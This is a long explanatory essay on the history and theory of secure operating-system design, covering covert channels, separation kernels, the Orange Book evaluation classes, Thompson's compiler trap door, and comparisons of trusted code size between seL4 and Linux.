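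The speed of such a channel determines how much harm it does. Sending one bit takes the sender's time to set the signal, the receiver's time to test it, and two switches of the processor between the programs. If these take 20, 10 and twice 5 milliseconds, a bit takes 40 milliseconds and the channel carries 25 bits a second. Other people's files will sometimes fill the disc at the wrong moment. If this corrupts a tenth of the bits at random, information theory gives the fraction that gets through:

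1 − H(0.1) = 1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53

The channel then carries about 13 bits a second. A one-megabyte document would take a week to leak, and a 256-bit encryption key would take about twenty seconds.

The Orange Book classed covert channels faster than 100 bits a second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals then ran at about that speed, and a computer that leaks secrets as fast as a terminal displays text can hardly be called secure. It considered channels below 1 bit a second acceptable in most settings, and recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds. These thresholds make sense for documents but offer little protection for keys, since a 256-bit key leaks in just over four minutes at 1 bit a second.

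The guide to covert channels in *The Rainbow Books*, the series of US government manuals that includes the Orange Book, covers eliminating a channel, limiting its bandwidth and auditing its use. Giving each label a fixed share of the disc would eliminate the disc-space channel, but would leave space idle whenever one share was full and another empty. Delaying the "disc full" message would slow the channel, but would also slow honest users.

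### Programs that must break the rules

Some useful programs cannot do their job without violating the \*-property. Rushby's example was the print spooler, which collects files waiting for the printer. It must run at the highest level to read everyone's files. After printing an Unclassified file, it should delete its copy, but deletion alters an Unclassified object, and the \*-property forbids a program running at a higher level from doing that. Designers made the spooler a trusted subject, exempt from the property, so that old copies would not pile up.

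A downgrader cannot do its job without the exemption. The ACCAT Guard passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages could go up freely, but a human officer had to approve each one going down. Its builders based it on KSOS, a kernel that permitted only upward flow, so trusted subjects had to bypass that restriction to send messages down. Verifying these subjects took far more resources than the builders had planned.

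Once a system has trusted subjects, a proof about its kernel no longer establishes that the system is secure. Rushby's deeper complaint was that nobody knew what to prove about these subjects. The model exempted them from the \*-property but gave no criterion for when they should be allowed to break it. For example, a print spooler should label each printout correctly and never mix two users' pages, but neither requirement follows from a rule about reading and writing.

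### Rushby's separation kernel

Rushby criticized the idea that a kernel should impose one policy on every part of a system. He imagined a system in which each user has a private computer, with cables running only to a shared file server and a shared printer server. Each server runs one program, and engineers can state exactly what that program must do. The rest of the security comes from the fact that no other cables connect the machines.

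A separation kernel reproduces this arrangement on one processor. It gives each component its own isolated environment, or regime, and allows only the communication channels specified in the design. It does not use labels, and the file server and printer server need no exemptions from it. Rushby's main example was a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. One regime, "red", handles unencrypted data, and another, "black", connects to the network. Red can send data to black only through the encryption unit or a small program, the censor, which checks that packet headers look like headers. The large and complicated red software needs no verification, because its only paths to the network run through those two parts.

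The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in England built such a kernel, the Secure User Environment, on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. The kernel occupied about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. Each regime had a fixed area of memory and ran until it gave up the processor, so the kernel needed no scheduler. The designers banned direct memory access and used special hardware to recover the lost speed. Each device belonged to one regime, and the kernel did little more than pass interrupts along.

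To prove that such a kernel allows no unintended channels, Rushby first cut the intended ones. If red and black communicate through a shared object X, he gave each its own copy, X₁ and X₂. If the two regimes are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them. Isolation means that each regime sees what it would see on a private machine. Let RED(S) be red's view of the machine's state S, and BLACK(S) black's. When an operation on red's behalf takes the machine from X to Y, where these now stand for states, two equations must hold:

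RED(Y) = the result of red's own operation on RED(X)

BLACK(Y) = BLACK(X)

Four further conditions cover devices and the choice of the next operation. For instance, activity by black's devices must not change red's view.

Rushby named this method proof of separability and argued that the usual method, information flow analysis, could not verify such a kernel. Information flow analysis labels each variable and forbids operations performed for red from accessing black's variables. But to switch from red to black, the kernel has to save red's registers and load black's, so the analysis rejects the switch even though it is safe. Proof of separability accepts the switch because it compares the values each regime sees.

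The kernel proof then covers only isolation, and each trusted component has its own specification and proof. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) completes this scheme for modern systems by also requiring engineers to prove that the system starts with the components and permissions in the design, and that untrusted components can do no harm even if they are malicious. In one of its examples, a phone runs two copies of Android, with encryption and device drivers in separate components. An attacker who takes over Android cannot switch off the encryption, because Android can reach the network and storage only through the encryption component.

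The printer server still depends on the file server, so their proofs are arguably not independent. Rushby replied that the same dependence exists in a conventional kernel, where it is harder to see. His approach makes the problem easier to state, but someone still has to decide what a correct spooler or censor does. Even then, a censor only reduces the rate at which red can covertly send data through packet headers. The six conditions also don't cover elapsed time, so in the Secure User Environment a regime with a clock could learn something from how long another had kept the processor. Rushby recommended the approach chiefly for small, special-purpose systems. He developed it in that direction in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 1984), after observing that kernels responsible for every trusted function tended to become large and unstructured.

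### Access lists and capabilities

A real system never stores the whole access matrix, because nearly all of its cells are empty. It can store each column with its object, as a list of the subjects who may use it (an access list), or each row with its subject, as a collection of unforgeable tokens called capabilities. Both methods hold the same permissions, but they behave differently when one program acts for another.

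Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler collected statistics about how customers used the programming language and kept them in a system directory called SYSX. The operators gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the compiler to open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

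Hardy could not find a single faulty line of code. The compiler could not reject every file in SYSX, because some customers had legitimate access to files there. Running the compiler with only the customer's rights, the right solution for Anderson's copying service, would have stopped it from writing its statistics. The compiler had both its own authority and the customer's, but no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a system call to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

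With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. The customer has no capability for the billing file, so they could not direct the output there. The capability that identifies the output file also grants permission to write to it.

Hardy found that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, though he worked for the company behind KeyKOS, a capability system. Access lists make it easier to see who can open the payroll file, because the list is stored with the file, while a capability system has to search every holder of capabilities. Withdrawing access is also simpler with a list. In a capability system, the owner has to plan for it by handing out a capability that points to an intermediary, which he can later disable.

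Capabilities would also have stopped Bob's calculator, since Alice would have had no reason to give it a capability for "plans". Capabilities alone would not stop a Trojan horse in a text editor, which needs access to the files Alice edits. If she let it read "plans" and append to "notes", it could copy "plans" into "notes", and a kernel would still need a rule like the \*-property to prevent that.

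## What happened to the kernels that were built?

From the early 1970s to 1990, the US government and several computer makers paid for a series of security kernels. Most remained prototypes or designs, but a few passed the government's strictest evaluation. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that in 2014 customers could still buy a descendant of only one of these kernels. Steven Lipner sat on Anderson's 1972 panel and later worked on kernels at MITRE and at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. The table covers seven projects. Its evaluation column uses the Orange Book's grades, which run from D (lowest) to A1 (highest).

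| System | Builders | Size or extent | Evaluation | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE kernel for the PDP-11/45 | MITRE for the Air Force, from 1973 | Prototype on a minicomputer | None | Remained a research prototype |
| Multics kernel | MIT, Honeywell, MITRE and the Air Force, 1974–77 | 54,000 lines, with a plan for about 26,000 | None, though ordinary Multics later earned B2 | Air Force suspended work in October 1976 |
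| PSOS (Provably Secure Operating System) | Stanford Research Institute for the NSA, 1970s | A design and a method of proof | None | A later project, the Secure Ada Target, built on the design |
| KSOS (Kernelized Secure Operating System) | Ford Aerospace and Honeywell, late 1970s | Two versions of a kernel supporting Unix | None | Served as the base for the ACCAT Guard |
| SCOMP (Secure Communications Processor) | Honeywell, from the mid-1970s | Minicomputer with its own kernel | A1 | BAE Systems still sold a descendant, STOP, in 2014 |
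| GEMSOS | Gemini Computers | Kernel for the mandatory rules of a network | A1, listed in 1994 | Never entered the mainstream market |
| VAX kernel | Digital, 1980s | 48,785 executable statements | Under evaluation for A1 | Digital cancelled it in 1990 |

### Halving the Multics supervisor

The Multics team wanted to put a kernel beneath a complete system that people already used. In 1974 the supervisor (the privileged part of Multics) and the login programs totaled 54,000 lines of source code, and perhaps a hundred or more programmers had worked on them. Schroeder (1975), in *Security Kernel Evaluation for Multics*, described the goal as a core so small and well structured that one expert could check it by reading the code.

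Schroeder used the principle of least common mechanism to decide what belonged in the kernel. The kernel needed only the code that maintains data that one user's program could influence and another's could observe, such as the code that shares files or divides up the processor. Library routines that keep each user's data separate could stay outside. Schroeder assumed that the library's programmers had not planted Trojan horses, which was a lot to assume because Karger and Schell had warned a year earlier about attackers planting code at the manufacturer.

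Schroeder, Clark and colleagues (1977), in *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project*, added up what the kernel could lose:

| Change | Lines saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Move most of the login and accounting programs out | 9,000 | Trial version |
| Rewrite assembly-language code in PL/I | 8,000 | Estimate from experiments |
| Move most of the network code out | 6,000 | Estimate |
| Move the linker out | 2,000 | Trial version |
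| Move part of the start-up code out | 2,000 | Estimate |
| Move some file-name handling out | 1,000 | Trial version |

The linker connects a running program to the library routines it calls. It made up only about 4% of the code but 11% of the points at which a user's program could call the supervisor. The name-handling code shrank to a quarter of its former size once it was moved out of the kernel, because most of its complexity had come from being there.

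Managing memory, switching the processor between programs, searching directories and enforcing access lists all had to stay in the kernel. The team had hoped to shrink this code too, but found that a better design removed connections between pieces of code more often than it removed code.

The page manager, process manager and segment manager depended on one another in a loop. When a program needed a page of memory that was on disc, the page manager called the process manager to run another program in the meantime. The process manager kept the details of idle programs in segments, so it relied on the segment manager, which relied on the page manager. Nobody could show that one of them was correct without assuming that the other two were. The new design broke the loop by splitting the process manager in two. The lower half ran a fixed number of simulated processors and kept their details permanently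 in main memory, so it never needed the page manager. The upper half shared these processors among any number of users' programs.

Features that looked simple to users also made the kernel complicated. For example, Multics did not charge for pages that contained only zeros, so the kernel had to check whether each page was all zeros before moving it out of memory. If a program read an all-zero page, the kernel had to allocate memory for it and update the owner's account. Reading therefore changed something that another user might notice, which could create a covert channel.

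In the trials, the linker ran somewhat slower outside the kernel, the name-handling code ran somewhat faster, and the login programs ran about 3% slower. Rewriting assembly code in PL/I cut the source code by more than half but more than doubled the number of machine instructions. The team concluded that a secure system "need have no performance penalty". The results did not fully support this, since nobody had finished the upper half of the process manager, and two-level process managers had a reputation for being slow.

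By 1977 the plan for checking the Multics kernel called for two or more teams of auditors, instead of the single expert Schroeder had envisaged. It also called for formal proofs where feasible, a period of ordinary use and an attack by a tiger team. None of this happened, because the money from the Air Force, the research agency ARPA and Honeywell had run out in 1976. The Air Force's data centre at the Pentagon did get a version of Multics with security labels, but it had no security kernel.

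### A ladder of seven classes

In the late 1970s the Department of Defense changed its strategy. Instead of paying contractors to build secure systems, it would publish criteria, evaluate commercial products against them free of charge, and list the ones that passed. It set up a centre for this at the NSA in 1981, with Roger Schell as deputy director. Marvin Schaefer became chief scientist the following April and helped write the criteria, and he later gave a candid account of the work. Much of what follows comes from Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*

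A MITRE report proposed that developers choose the requirements that suited each application. Schell instead wanted a few classes in strict order, because the officials who bought computers knew how to specify purchases but could not judge competing technical ideas. Schell's proposal was adopted. A colleague, Dan Edwards, modelled the labels on bond ratings, with numbers that rise within each letter, so that nobody could later add an easier class at the bottom of a division.

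The first draft, in May 1982, gave a real or planned system as an example of each class:

| Class | What it adds | Example in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; the product failed to reach a higher class | None |
| C1 | Users log in and control access to their files, and the system protects itself | Unix |
| C2 | A record of what each individual does | RACF, an IBM security add-on |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory rules for some subjects and objects | GCOS with labels added |
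| B2 | Mandatory rules for everything visible outside the TCB, a model of the policy, and attention to covert channels | Multics with labels |
| B3 | A TCB that meets the reference monitor requirements and excludes code irrelevant to security | The planned Multics kernel |
| A1 | A formal specification, verified against the model, and controlled delivery | KSOS, SCOMP |

A1 is essentially B3 with a verified design. B3 already requires the TCB to mediate every access, resist tampering and be simple enough to analyse, so A1 adds evidence rather than stronger protection. Developers must write a formal specification of the TCB's interface and show that it satisfies the policy model. They must also control how copies reach customers, which guards against trap doors like the one Karger and Schell distributed through Honeywell.

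The draft also had a class A2, which extended the proof from the design to the code. A2 was removed in January 1983 because nobody could yet meet it.

The division of requirements among the classes wasn't entirely logical. The published criteria require B3 systems to let a file's owner list people who may not use it. According to Schaefer, this requirement went into B3 because the other classes were ruled out. B1 was supposed to add only labels and A1 only verification, B2 was already hard enough, and C2 already had the new audit requirement. The writers didn't notice that the rule was ambiguous when a person was on a file's access list and also belonged to a group on its exclusion list. Schaefer later thought they should have left the requirement out or published a model of it first.

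The term "trusted computing base" came out of an argument over security kernels. Critics thought that checking every access in one central kernel would be too slow. They also pointed to parts such as the scheduler, which needs information from every security level to decide efficiently which program runs next, so even a correct scheduler can serve as a covert channel. Researchers responded by calling systems "trusted" instead of "secure" and replacing "security kernel" with "trusted computing base". Schaefer regretted that the change in terms also led people to abandon Anderson's third requirement, which he took to be about conceptual simplicity.

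The first draft of the Orange Book drew enough comments to fill several file drawers. Publication slipped from October 1982 to August 1983, and the book became a Department of Defense standard after another two years of negotiation.

### Digital builds for the top class

Digital began planning better security for its VAX computers in mid-1979. Karger, Zurko and colleagues explained in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* why they rejected the obvious design, a kernel with an imitation of VMS, Digital's own operating system, running on top. The imitation would have cost about as much to develop as VMS itself, and Digital would have had to revise it whenever VMS changed. Customers increasingly wanted Unix as well, which would have required a second imitation.

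The team built a virtual-machine monitor instead. The kernel simulated several VAX computers on one machine, and each could run VMS or Digital's version of Unix with few modifications. The hardware interface was simpler than an operating system's and changed less often. The kernel enforced mandatory rules and access lists on whole virtual machines and virtual discs. It did not track the files and users inside them, so the two operating systems could stay outside the TCB.

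The VAX had four privilege levels, and VMS used all of them, which left none for a kernel underneath. The team reserved the most privileged level for the kernel and ran the top two levels of each virtual machine together at the second level of the real machine. They modified the processor's microcode, the built-in instructions that control the hardware, to hide the change from VMS. Combining the two levels weakened the boundary between them inside each virtual machine, but VMS already let programs at the second level move freely to the first, so little security was lost.

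The kernel contained 48,785 executable statements, nearly twice the 26,000 lines planned for Multics. The team relied less on keeping the kernel small than on building it in layers, an approach they took largely from the Multics project. Each layer was supposed to use only the layers below it, so that engineers could test it without the ones above. The hardware did not enforce this rule, because every layer ran at the same privilege level. The engineers used software tools to list what each layer depended on, and they found and corrected several calls from lower layers to higher ones.

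The designers left out features to keep the kernel simple. The kernel gave each virtual machine a fixed amount of memory, so it did not have to move pages to and from disc itself. A Trojan horse inside a virtual machine could alter an administrator's command, so to complete a sensitive command, the administrator pressed a key that connected the terminal directly to the kernel. The kernel then displayed what it was about to do and waited for approval.

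On a typical day, about 40 engineers and managers developed the kernel on a VAX 8800 running the kernel itself. They believed that no earlier security kernel had supported its own development team. Their daily use is better evidence of adequate speed than a benchmark because they had deadlines, although they also had a stake in the result.

Digital cancelled the project in 1990, during its A1 evaluation. Lipner attributes the cancellation to an insufficient market. The developers had already described the market for A1 systems as limited and had expected export controls on a secure version of VMS. They had also not yet added high-speed networking, just as buyers were connecting their computers to each other.

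### Evaluation by case law

The Orange Book seemed precise to the people who wrote it, but they often disagreed when asked what a phrase meant. The evaluators therefore began recording their decisions as precedents, as courts do. A decision could take from weeks to years, and a developer could not safely settle a design while waiting for one. For example, the C2 rules allow a system to protect only some of its objects, so evaluators had to decide whether a program outside the protected set could open a file inside it. Questions of this kind held up products for months. Schaefer noted that the decisions always seemed to add requirements, a tendency that became known as criteria creep.

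Relations between vendors and evaluators became strained. The evaluators were often recent graduates, and vendors complained that they knew less than the engineers whose work they were judging. By the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding design documents even for C2 products, so vendors hired people to write documents that their own engineers did not use. Lipner quotes an online discussion in which one contributor defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

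By the time a product passed evaluation, the version on sale was usually several maintenance releases newer than the certified one. The centre introduced a shorter procedure for updates, but during Schaefer's time there nobody agreed on how to apply it at B2 and above. Some vendors gave up because their hardware became obsolete during the evaluation.

The all-or-nothing classes also produced odd grades. RACF, the draft's example of C2, was the only product ever to receive C1. Schaefer, who presented the certificate to IBM, said this was because customers could switch off the audit record to save time. Lipner remembered the problem as new files that could contain data left over from deleted ones, but added that the available documents do not give the reason. KVM/370, a virtual-machine kernel that the System Development Corporation built between 1976 and 1982, had the architecture and verification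 for A1. But it could not distinguish individual users inside its virtual machines, so Schaefer thought it would have received a D. Digital's team faced the same problem and suggested running one user per virtual machine or putting a C2 operating system inside each one.

Buyers sometimes asked for too low a rating and sometimes for too high a one. When Multics became the first B2 product on the list, a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force ask for B2 because only one product could qualify. Other buyers demanded A1 where B1 would have been enough, for systems whose users were all cleared for nearly everything on the machine. At least one demanded A2, a class that did not exist. More than one agency wanted to make the standard optional because nobody had officially confirmed that there was a threat. The centre's staff could not persuade their own director to use a product from the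 list.

In 1987 the government issued a policy requiring agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". This increased the number of evaluations but moved the effort to the lower classes. Lipner's yearly figures for 1984 to 1998, which count some products more than once, add up to 76 evaluations. Of these, 61 were at B1 or below and only four were at A1.

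European countries had meanwhile developed their own criteria, so vendors who sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. In 1999 governments replaced the competing schemes with the Common Criteria, under which a published "protection profile" lists the requirements for a type of product. This was the menu approach that Schell's opponents had wanted in 1982. Schaefer thought it harmful because even sophisticated customers would struggle to compare products that met slightly different lists.

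By 2005 some member countries were questioning the scheme, because evaluated products had held up no better under attack than unevaluated ones. In 2014 the US branch decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth the cost and limited them to tests of specified features, a kind of evidence that Anderson's panel had considered weak in 1972.

### Did anyone want them?

Lipner thinks there was little demand. The government was too small a market to change how companies built products, and commercial customers did not want mandatory controls. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, then gave it away to a security company. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* also says commercial products lack such features because development costs are high and there are few users.

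There is also evidence that people disliked using these systems. ADEPT-50 labelled new files automatically and let people open one only if they could use every file its author had opened in the same session. Pentagon staff often created files that nobody could reopen. In the Naval Research Laboratory's experiment with military email, a system based on the Bell–LaPadula rules was almost unusable.

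Schell argues that verified protection was practical and in use before the industry abandoned it. SCOMP and GEMSOS both earned an A1 rating, and Digital's engineers did their daily work on a kernel designed to meet A1. In 2002 Karger and Schell judged that the Multics of the 1970s was more secure than the systems on sale that year. Schaefer blamed the evaluators more than the buyers, and thought that uncertainty about the cost and length of evaluations had driven vendors away.

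Schell, who had helped design GEMSOS, and Lipner, who had worked on the VAX kernel that Digital cancelled, were both close to the events they describe. The record supports Schell's view that engineers could build such systems. Lipner better explains why they disappeared, although the low sales are weaker evidence than they look. Evaluation added cost and delay, so buyers could rarely choose a kernel at an ordinary price on current hardware. Even with a quicker evaluation, though, the email system would have been unusable.

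The complaints were mostly about labels, which are a matter of policy, whereas a small, well-checked TCB can enforce whatever policy the owner chooses. The Orange Book required labels in every class above C2, so a customer who wanted strong assurance with ordinary permissions had no class to ask for. Rushby's separation kernel shows that strong assurance does not require labels. Buyers therefore rejected the combination of assurance and labels, and how they would have responded to assurance alone is unknown.

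### What ordinary systems kept

Windows NT, which Microsoft released in 1993, has a component called the Security Reference Monitor. When a program asks to open a file, the monitor compares the program's access token, which identifies the user and the user's groups, with the file's access list. If the list permits the access, Windows gives the program a handle that records what the program may do with the file, and checks later requests against the handle. The security kernels used a similar two-stage scheme.

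Linux has had a comparable arrangement since 2003. The kernel has calls, known as hooks, at the points where a program is about to gain access to something such as a file or a network connection. Each hook calls an optional security module, which can refuse an access that the ordinary permissions allow. One such module, the NSA's SELinux, enforces mandatory rules.

Lipner thought that Red Hat's version of Linux with SELinux might have qualified for B1, and that few people outside national security work used such controls. But around the time he wrote, Google's Android was starting to enforce SELinux rules on ordinary phones. Mandatory control proved acceptable there once Google and the phone makers wrote the rules and owners never had to see a label.

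Neither Windows nor Linux kept its trusted code small. The Windows monitor and the Linux hooks run in privileged mode alongside the rest of the kernel and its drivers, which in Linux total tens of millions of lines of source code. Complete mediation depends on programmers remembering to put a hook on every path to an object, and a bug in any driver can defeat the checks.

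## What has to be trusted, and does a smaller trusted part make a system safer?

The trusted computing base for a given rule includes every part of the system where a mistake or a hostile change could break that rule. This can include parts whose makers never thought about security.

Suppose a company signs its software on a server that holds a secret key. Anyone who learned the key could pass off a malicious program as the company's own, so the rule is that only the signing program may read it. A part that can crash the server but cannot reveal the key is therefore outside the trusted computing base for this rule.

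### Three ways to build the server

On ordinary Linux, the signing program keeps the key in its own memory, which the kernel and all its drivers and file systems can read. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) puts the Linux kernel at 26 million lines. Much of that is drivers that never load because this server lacks the hardware, but a bug in any part that does load can expose the key. Any program with full administrator rights can also read the key.

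On the microkernel seL4, the signing program runs in an isolated component and the network and file-system code in others. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a research drone with this structure. One small component held the cryptographic keys and checked every radio message. The camera software and the Wi-Fi link ran under Linux in a virtual machine that could only exchange messages with that component, so an attacker who took over Linux would still not have the keys.

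The signing server could use the same design if it encrypted the stored copy of the key, which the file system could otherwise read. The hardware must also stop devices from copying data into memory they should not access. The kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. The TCB also includes the signing program and the program that allocates memory at startup. As the first *seL4* paper points out, moving memory allocation out of the kernel does not remove it from the TCB.

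The third version runs in a hardware enclave, a region of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Intel's SGX protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so a company can rent a server without trusting the cloud provider's software. The processor also signs a report, called an attestation, that identifies the software started in the protected region, and the company checks this report before sending the key. If the protected virtual machine runs Linux, however, that copy of Linux can read the key.

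| Part | Linux | Microkernel (seL4) | Protected virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted, including its memory encryption and built-in keys |
| Firmware and start-up code | Trusted | Trusted | The processor's firmware and the virtual machine's start-up code |
| Kernel | 26 million lines in 2018 | 10,000–12,000 lines | The provider's is off the list, but the company's own is on it |
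| Drivers | Trusted, within the kernel's total | Off the list | The provider's are off the list, but the company's own are on it |
| Compiler | GCC, with hundreds of thousands of lines | Trusted for the signing program, while a proof covers the kernel | Trusted |
| Update keys | The Linux distributor's | Those of whoever supplies the system | The distributor's and the processor maker's |
| Administrators | Everyone with full rights | Whoever can install a new system | The company's own, and the provider's if they can reach the hardware |

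Whoever holds the key that signs the server's updates must also be trusted, which is easy to forget. They can replace the kernel with one that sends out the secret, and every check on the server will accept the replacement.

### Why the compiler is on the list

Karger and Schell warned in 1974 that a malicious compiler could insert a trap door into the programs it translates. Thompson explained how he built such a compiler in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

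Thompson began with a harmless example of a compiler that contains information missing from its source code. Programmers write the C compiler in C and use each version to compile the next. Suppose they want the compiler to recognise `\v` as a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognise `\v`, so they first write 11 in the source and compile it. The new compiler does recognise `\v`, so they can replace 11 with `\v` in the source and compile again. The number is no longer in the source, but every later compiler still translates `\v` to 11.

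Thompson changed a compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a trap door that accepted a password of his choosing. A second change made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the compiled program. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. Anyone who read the source would then find nothing wrong, but recompiling it with the altered compiler would bring the trap door back.

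According to the online notes *Trusting Trust*, Thompson later confirmed that he had done this inside Bell Labs. A colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because Thompson's code mishandled a piece of text. His colleagues rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, which accidentally removed the trap door.

Reproducible builds are a partial defence. Several people compile the same source independently and compare the results byte for byte, so they can detect a copy that someone altered on the distributor's machine. If they all use the same corrupted compiler, though, their copies will match and all contain the trap door. David Wheeler worked out a test for this case in his doctoral dissertation. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the source again. If the suspect compiler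 has not been corrupted and the process is repeatable, this final output will be identical to what the suspect produces from its own source. To hide a trap door from this test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways.

seL4's developers instead have a tool prove that the compiled kernel does what its C source says, which takes GCC off the list for the kernel. Both remedies stop at the processor's instructions. Thompson warned that a trap door becomes harder to detect the lower it sits, and that one in the processor's microcode would be almost impossible to find.

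### Counting the faults

Gernot Heiser, who helped create seL4, uses a rule of thumb of one to three faults per thousand lines in the 2026 article *seL4*. The estimates for the two kernels are then:

| | Lines | Expected faults |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 26,000,000 | 26,000 to 78,000 |
| Microkernel | 10,000 | 10 to 30 |

Biggs and colleagues used a more generous rate of half a fault per thousand lines, which still gives Linux about 13,000.

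Most faults do not help an attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred lets a program break out of its isolation. Linux would then have between 260 and 780 such faults, while the microkernel would have a 74 to 90 per cent chance of having none (0.99³⁰ to 0.99¹⁰). Only a proof could show for certain that it had none, and 10,000 lines are few enough to prove. Small size alone does not guarantee security, and Heiser notes that people have found critical flaws in the commercial microkernel systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx.

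Fault estimates don't measure how much harm each fault does. To find out, Biggs and colleagues took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical (at least 9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale) as of late 2017. They asked what an attacker could have done with each one if Linux's functions had run as separate components on seL4. They imagined the target as a bug-free program that needed the network, stored files and the display. Two of the three researchers classified each flaw independently, assuming the worst that its description allowed, and the third settled disagreements. They could not classify three of the flaws because there was too little information.

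| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Program unaffected | 33 | 29% |
| Program unaffected if the kernel is also proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only shut down one service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 was in a driver for wireless peripherals. A subtraction could produce a negative number that the driver then treated as a huge length, so a crafted network packet could overwrite memory in the Linux kernel. On a microkernel, the attacker would control only that driver, which the program does not use. A microkernel would not protect against another flaw, in a phone's touchscreen driver. That driver needed access to an internal connection that also allowed it to replace the phone's unsigned firmware, and an attacker who controls the firmware controls the phone before any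 kernel starts.

Biggs and colleagues concluded that 96 per cent of the flaws would no longer be critical. However, the largest group would still let an attacker read or change data, which might be all an attacker needs in the signing server. They also assumed that programs would be written to distrust the services they use, for example by encrypting their files, and conceded that this was a best case. The severity of one file-system flaw depends on this assumption. They class it as only a loss of service in the paper's text, because a careful program would have encrypted its files, but as exposing data in the full list.

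The study has other weaknesses. The operating system was hypothetical, so its own bugs were not counted. Heiser was one of the judges and had an obvious interest in the result. The reported statistical uncertainty was about nine percentage points. These weaknesses don't undermine the finding that the design would have helped with most of the flaws, but the figure of 40 per cent of flaws eliminated is better supported than the 96 per cent figure.

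A component design can also reduce the amount of code. Heiser's group has a 569-line driver for one Ethernet controller, written by a second-year student, whereas the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775 lines. The shorter driver could be small because a separate component decides how programs share the device. At one to three faults per thousand lines, the Linux driver would have 5 to 14 faults and the shorter one about one. Rewriting every driver is impractical, so the group's system can also run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine. The system then includes the larger driver's code again, but the virtual machine isolates it from the key.

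### Is a line count worth anything?

Lines of code are a crude measure of how many faults a kernel has. Published estimates range from 0.5 to 6 faults per thousand lines, and microkernel code probably has more faults per line than average, because reducing a kernel to its essentials leaves parts that depend heavily on one another.

The history of two mail servers shows how much density can vary. Bernstein (2007), in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, compared his program qmail with Sendmail, then the most popular mail server. In early 1997 Sendmail had 209,955 words of code and qmail 117,685, a ratio of 1.8. Bernstein knew of four bugs in qmail 1.0, while Sendmail's release notes listed hundreds. Size cannot account for that gap, and Bernstein credited years of removing error-prone habits from his programming. (His claim that nobody had found a security hole in qmail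 did not last. In 2020 the security company Qualys exploited an overflow that a researcher had reported in 2005 and Bernstein had dismissed.)

Careful programming might matter more than size when one program is at most twice as large as the other. Linux is about 2,600 times as large as seL4, so seL4 would need about 2,600 times as many faults per line to contain as many faults.

### Moving trust without removing it

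Bernstein objected more sharply to the way engineers usually apply least privilege. qmail ran as several programs under separate accounts, and according to its documentation, an intruder who captured five of them still could not take over the machine. Ten years later Bernstein thought this was beside the point, because an intruder who captured only the program that sends mail out could read and alter everybody's outgoing messages, which was exactly what users wanted to prevent. He called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong", because limiting what a program can do to the machine does not make the program untrusted.

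Bernstein contrasted this with a program that decompresses a picture. If the program can only read that one file and write one picture, an attacker who takes it over can produce any picture he likes, but he could have done that anyway by sending a different file. No bug in the program can break the user's rule, so the program really is outside the TCB. Bernstein requires that such a program handle data from only one source. A mail reader handles messages from many senders, and the operating system does nothing to stop one message from tampering with another inside the mail reader.

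The signing server has the same problem. Isolating the key in its own component prevents an attacker who captures the network-facing software from copying the key, but he may still be able to ask that component to sign his malicious program. If only approved software may be signed, whatever approves it must also be trusted, and that includes the large front end unless approval happens somewhere else.

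The programmer's blog post *Qmail retrospective* (2025) defends least privilege by arguing that an attacker who crashes an online shop does less harm than one who steals its customers' names, addresses and credit cards. Both positions fit the Linux study. The 29 per cent of flaws that no longer affected the program were in code that had been removed from its TCB, and the 38 per cent that still exposed data were in services it continued to rely on. Splitting up a system limits the damage in both cases, but it reduces what the program has to trust only in the first.

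Bernstein still saw value in small TCBs. He thought it conceivable that programmers would one day remove every bug from a laptop's millions of lines of code, but he expected that confining code like the picture converter would be cheaper and more reliable.

### What isolation costs in speed

When a program requests a service from Linux, the processor switches mode twice, into privileged mode and back. On a microkernel, the request goes through the kernel to another program and the answer returns the same way, which takes four mode switches and two changes of memory map. The microkernels of the 1980s were slow, and IBM lost about $2 billion on one system built around them. In 1993 the L4 kernel, from which seL4 descends, showed that most of the delay came from poor design. A round trip on L4 kernels takes about 500 to 800 processor cycles, well under a microsecond.

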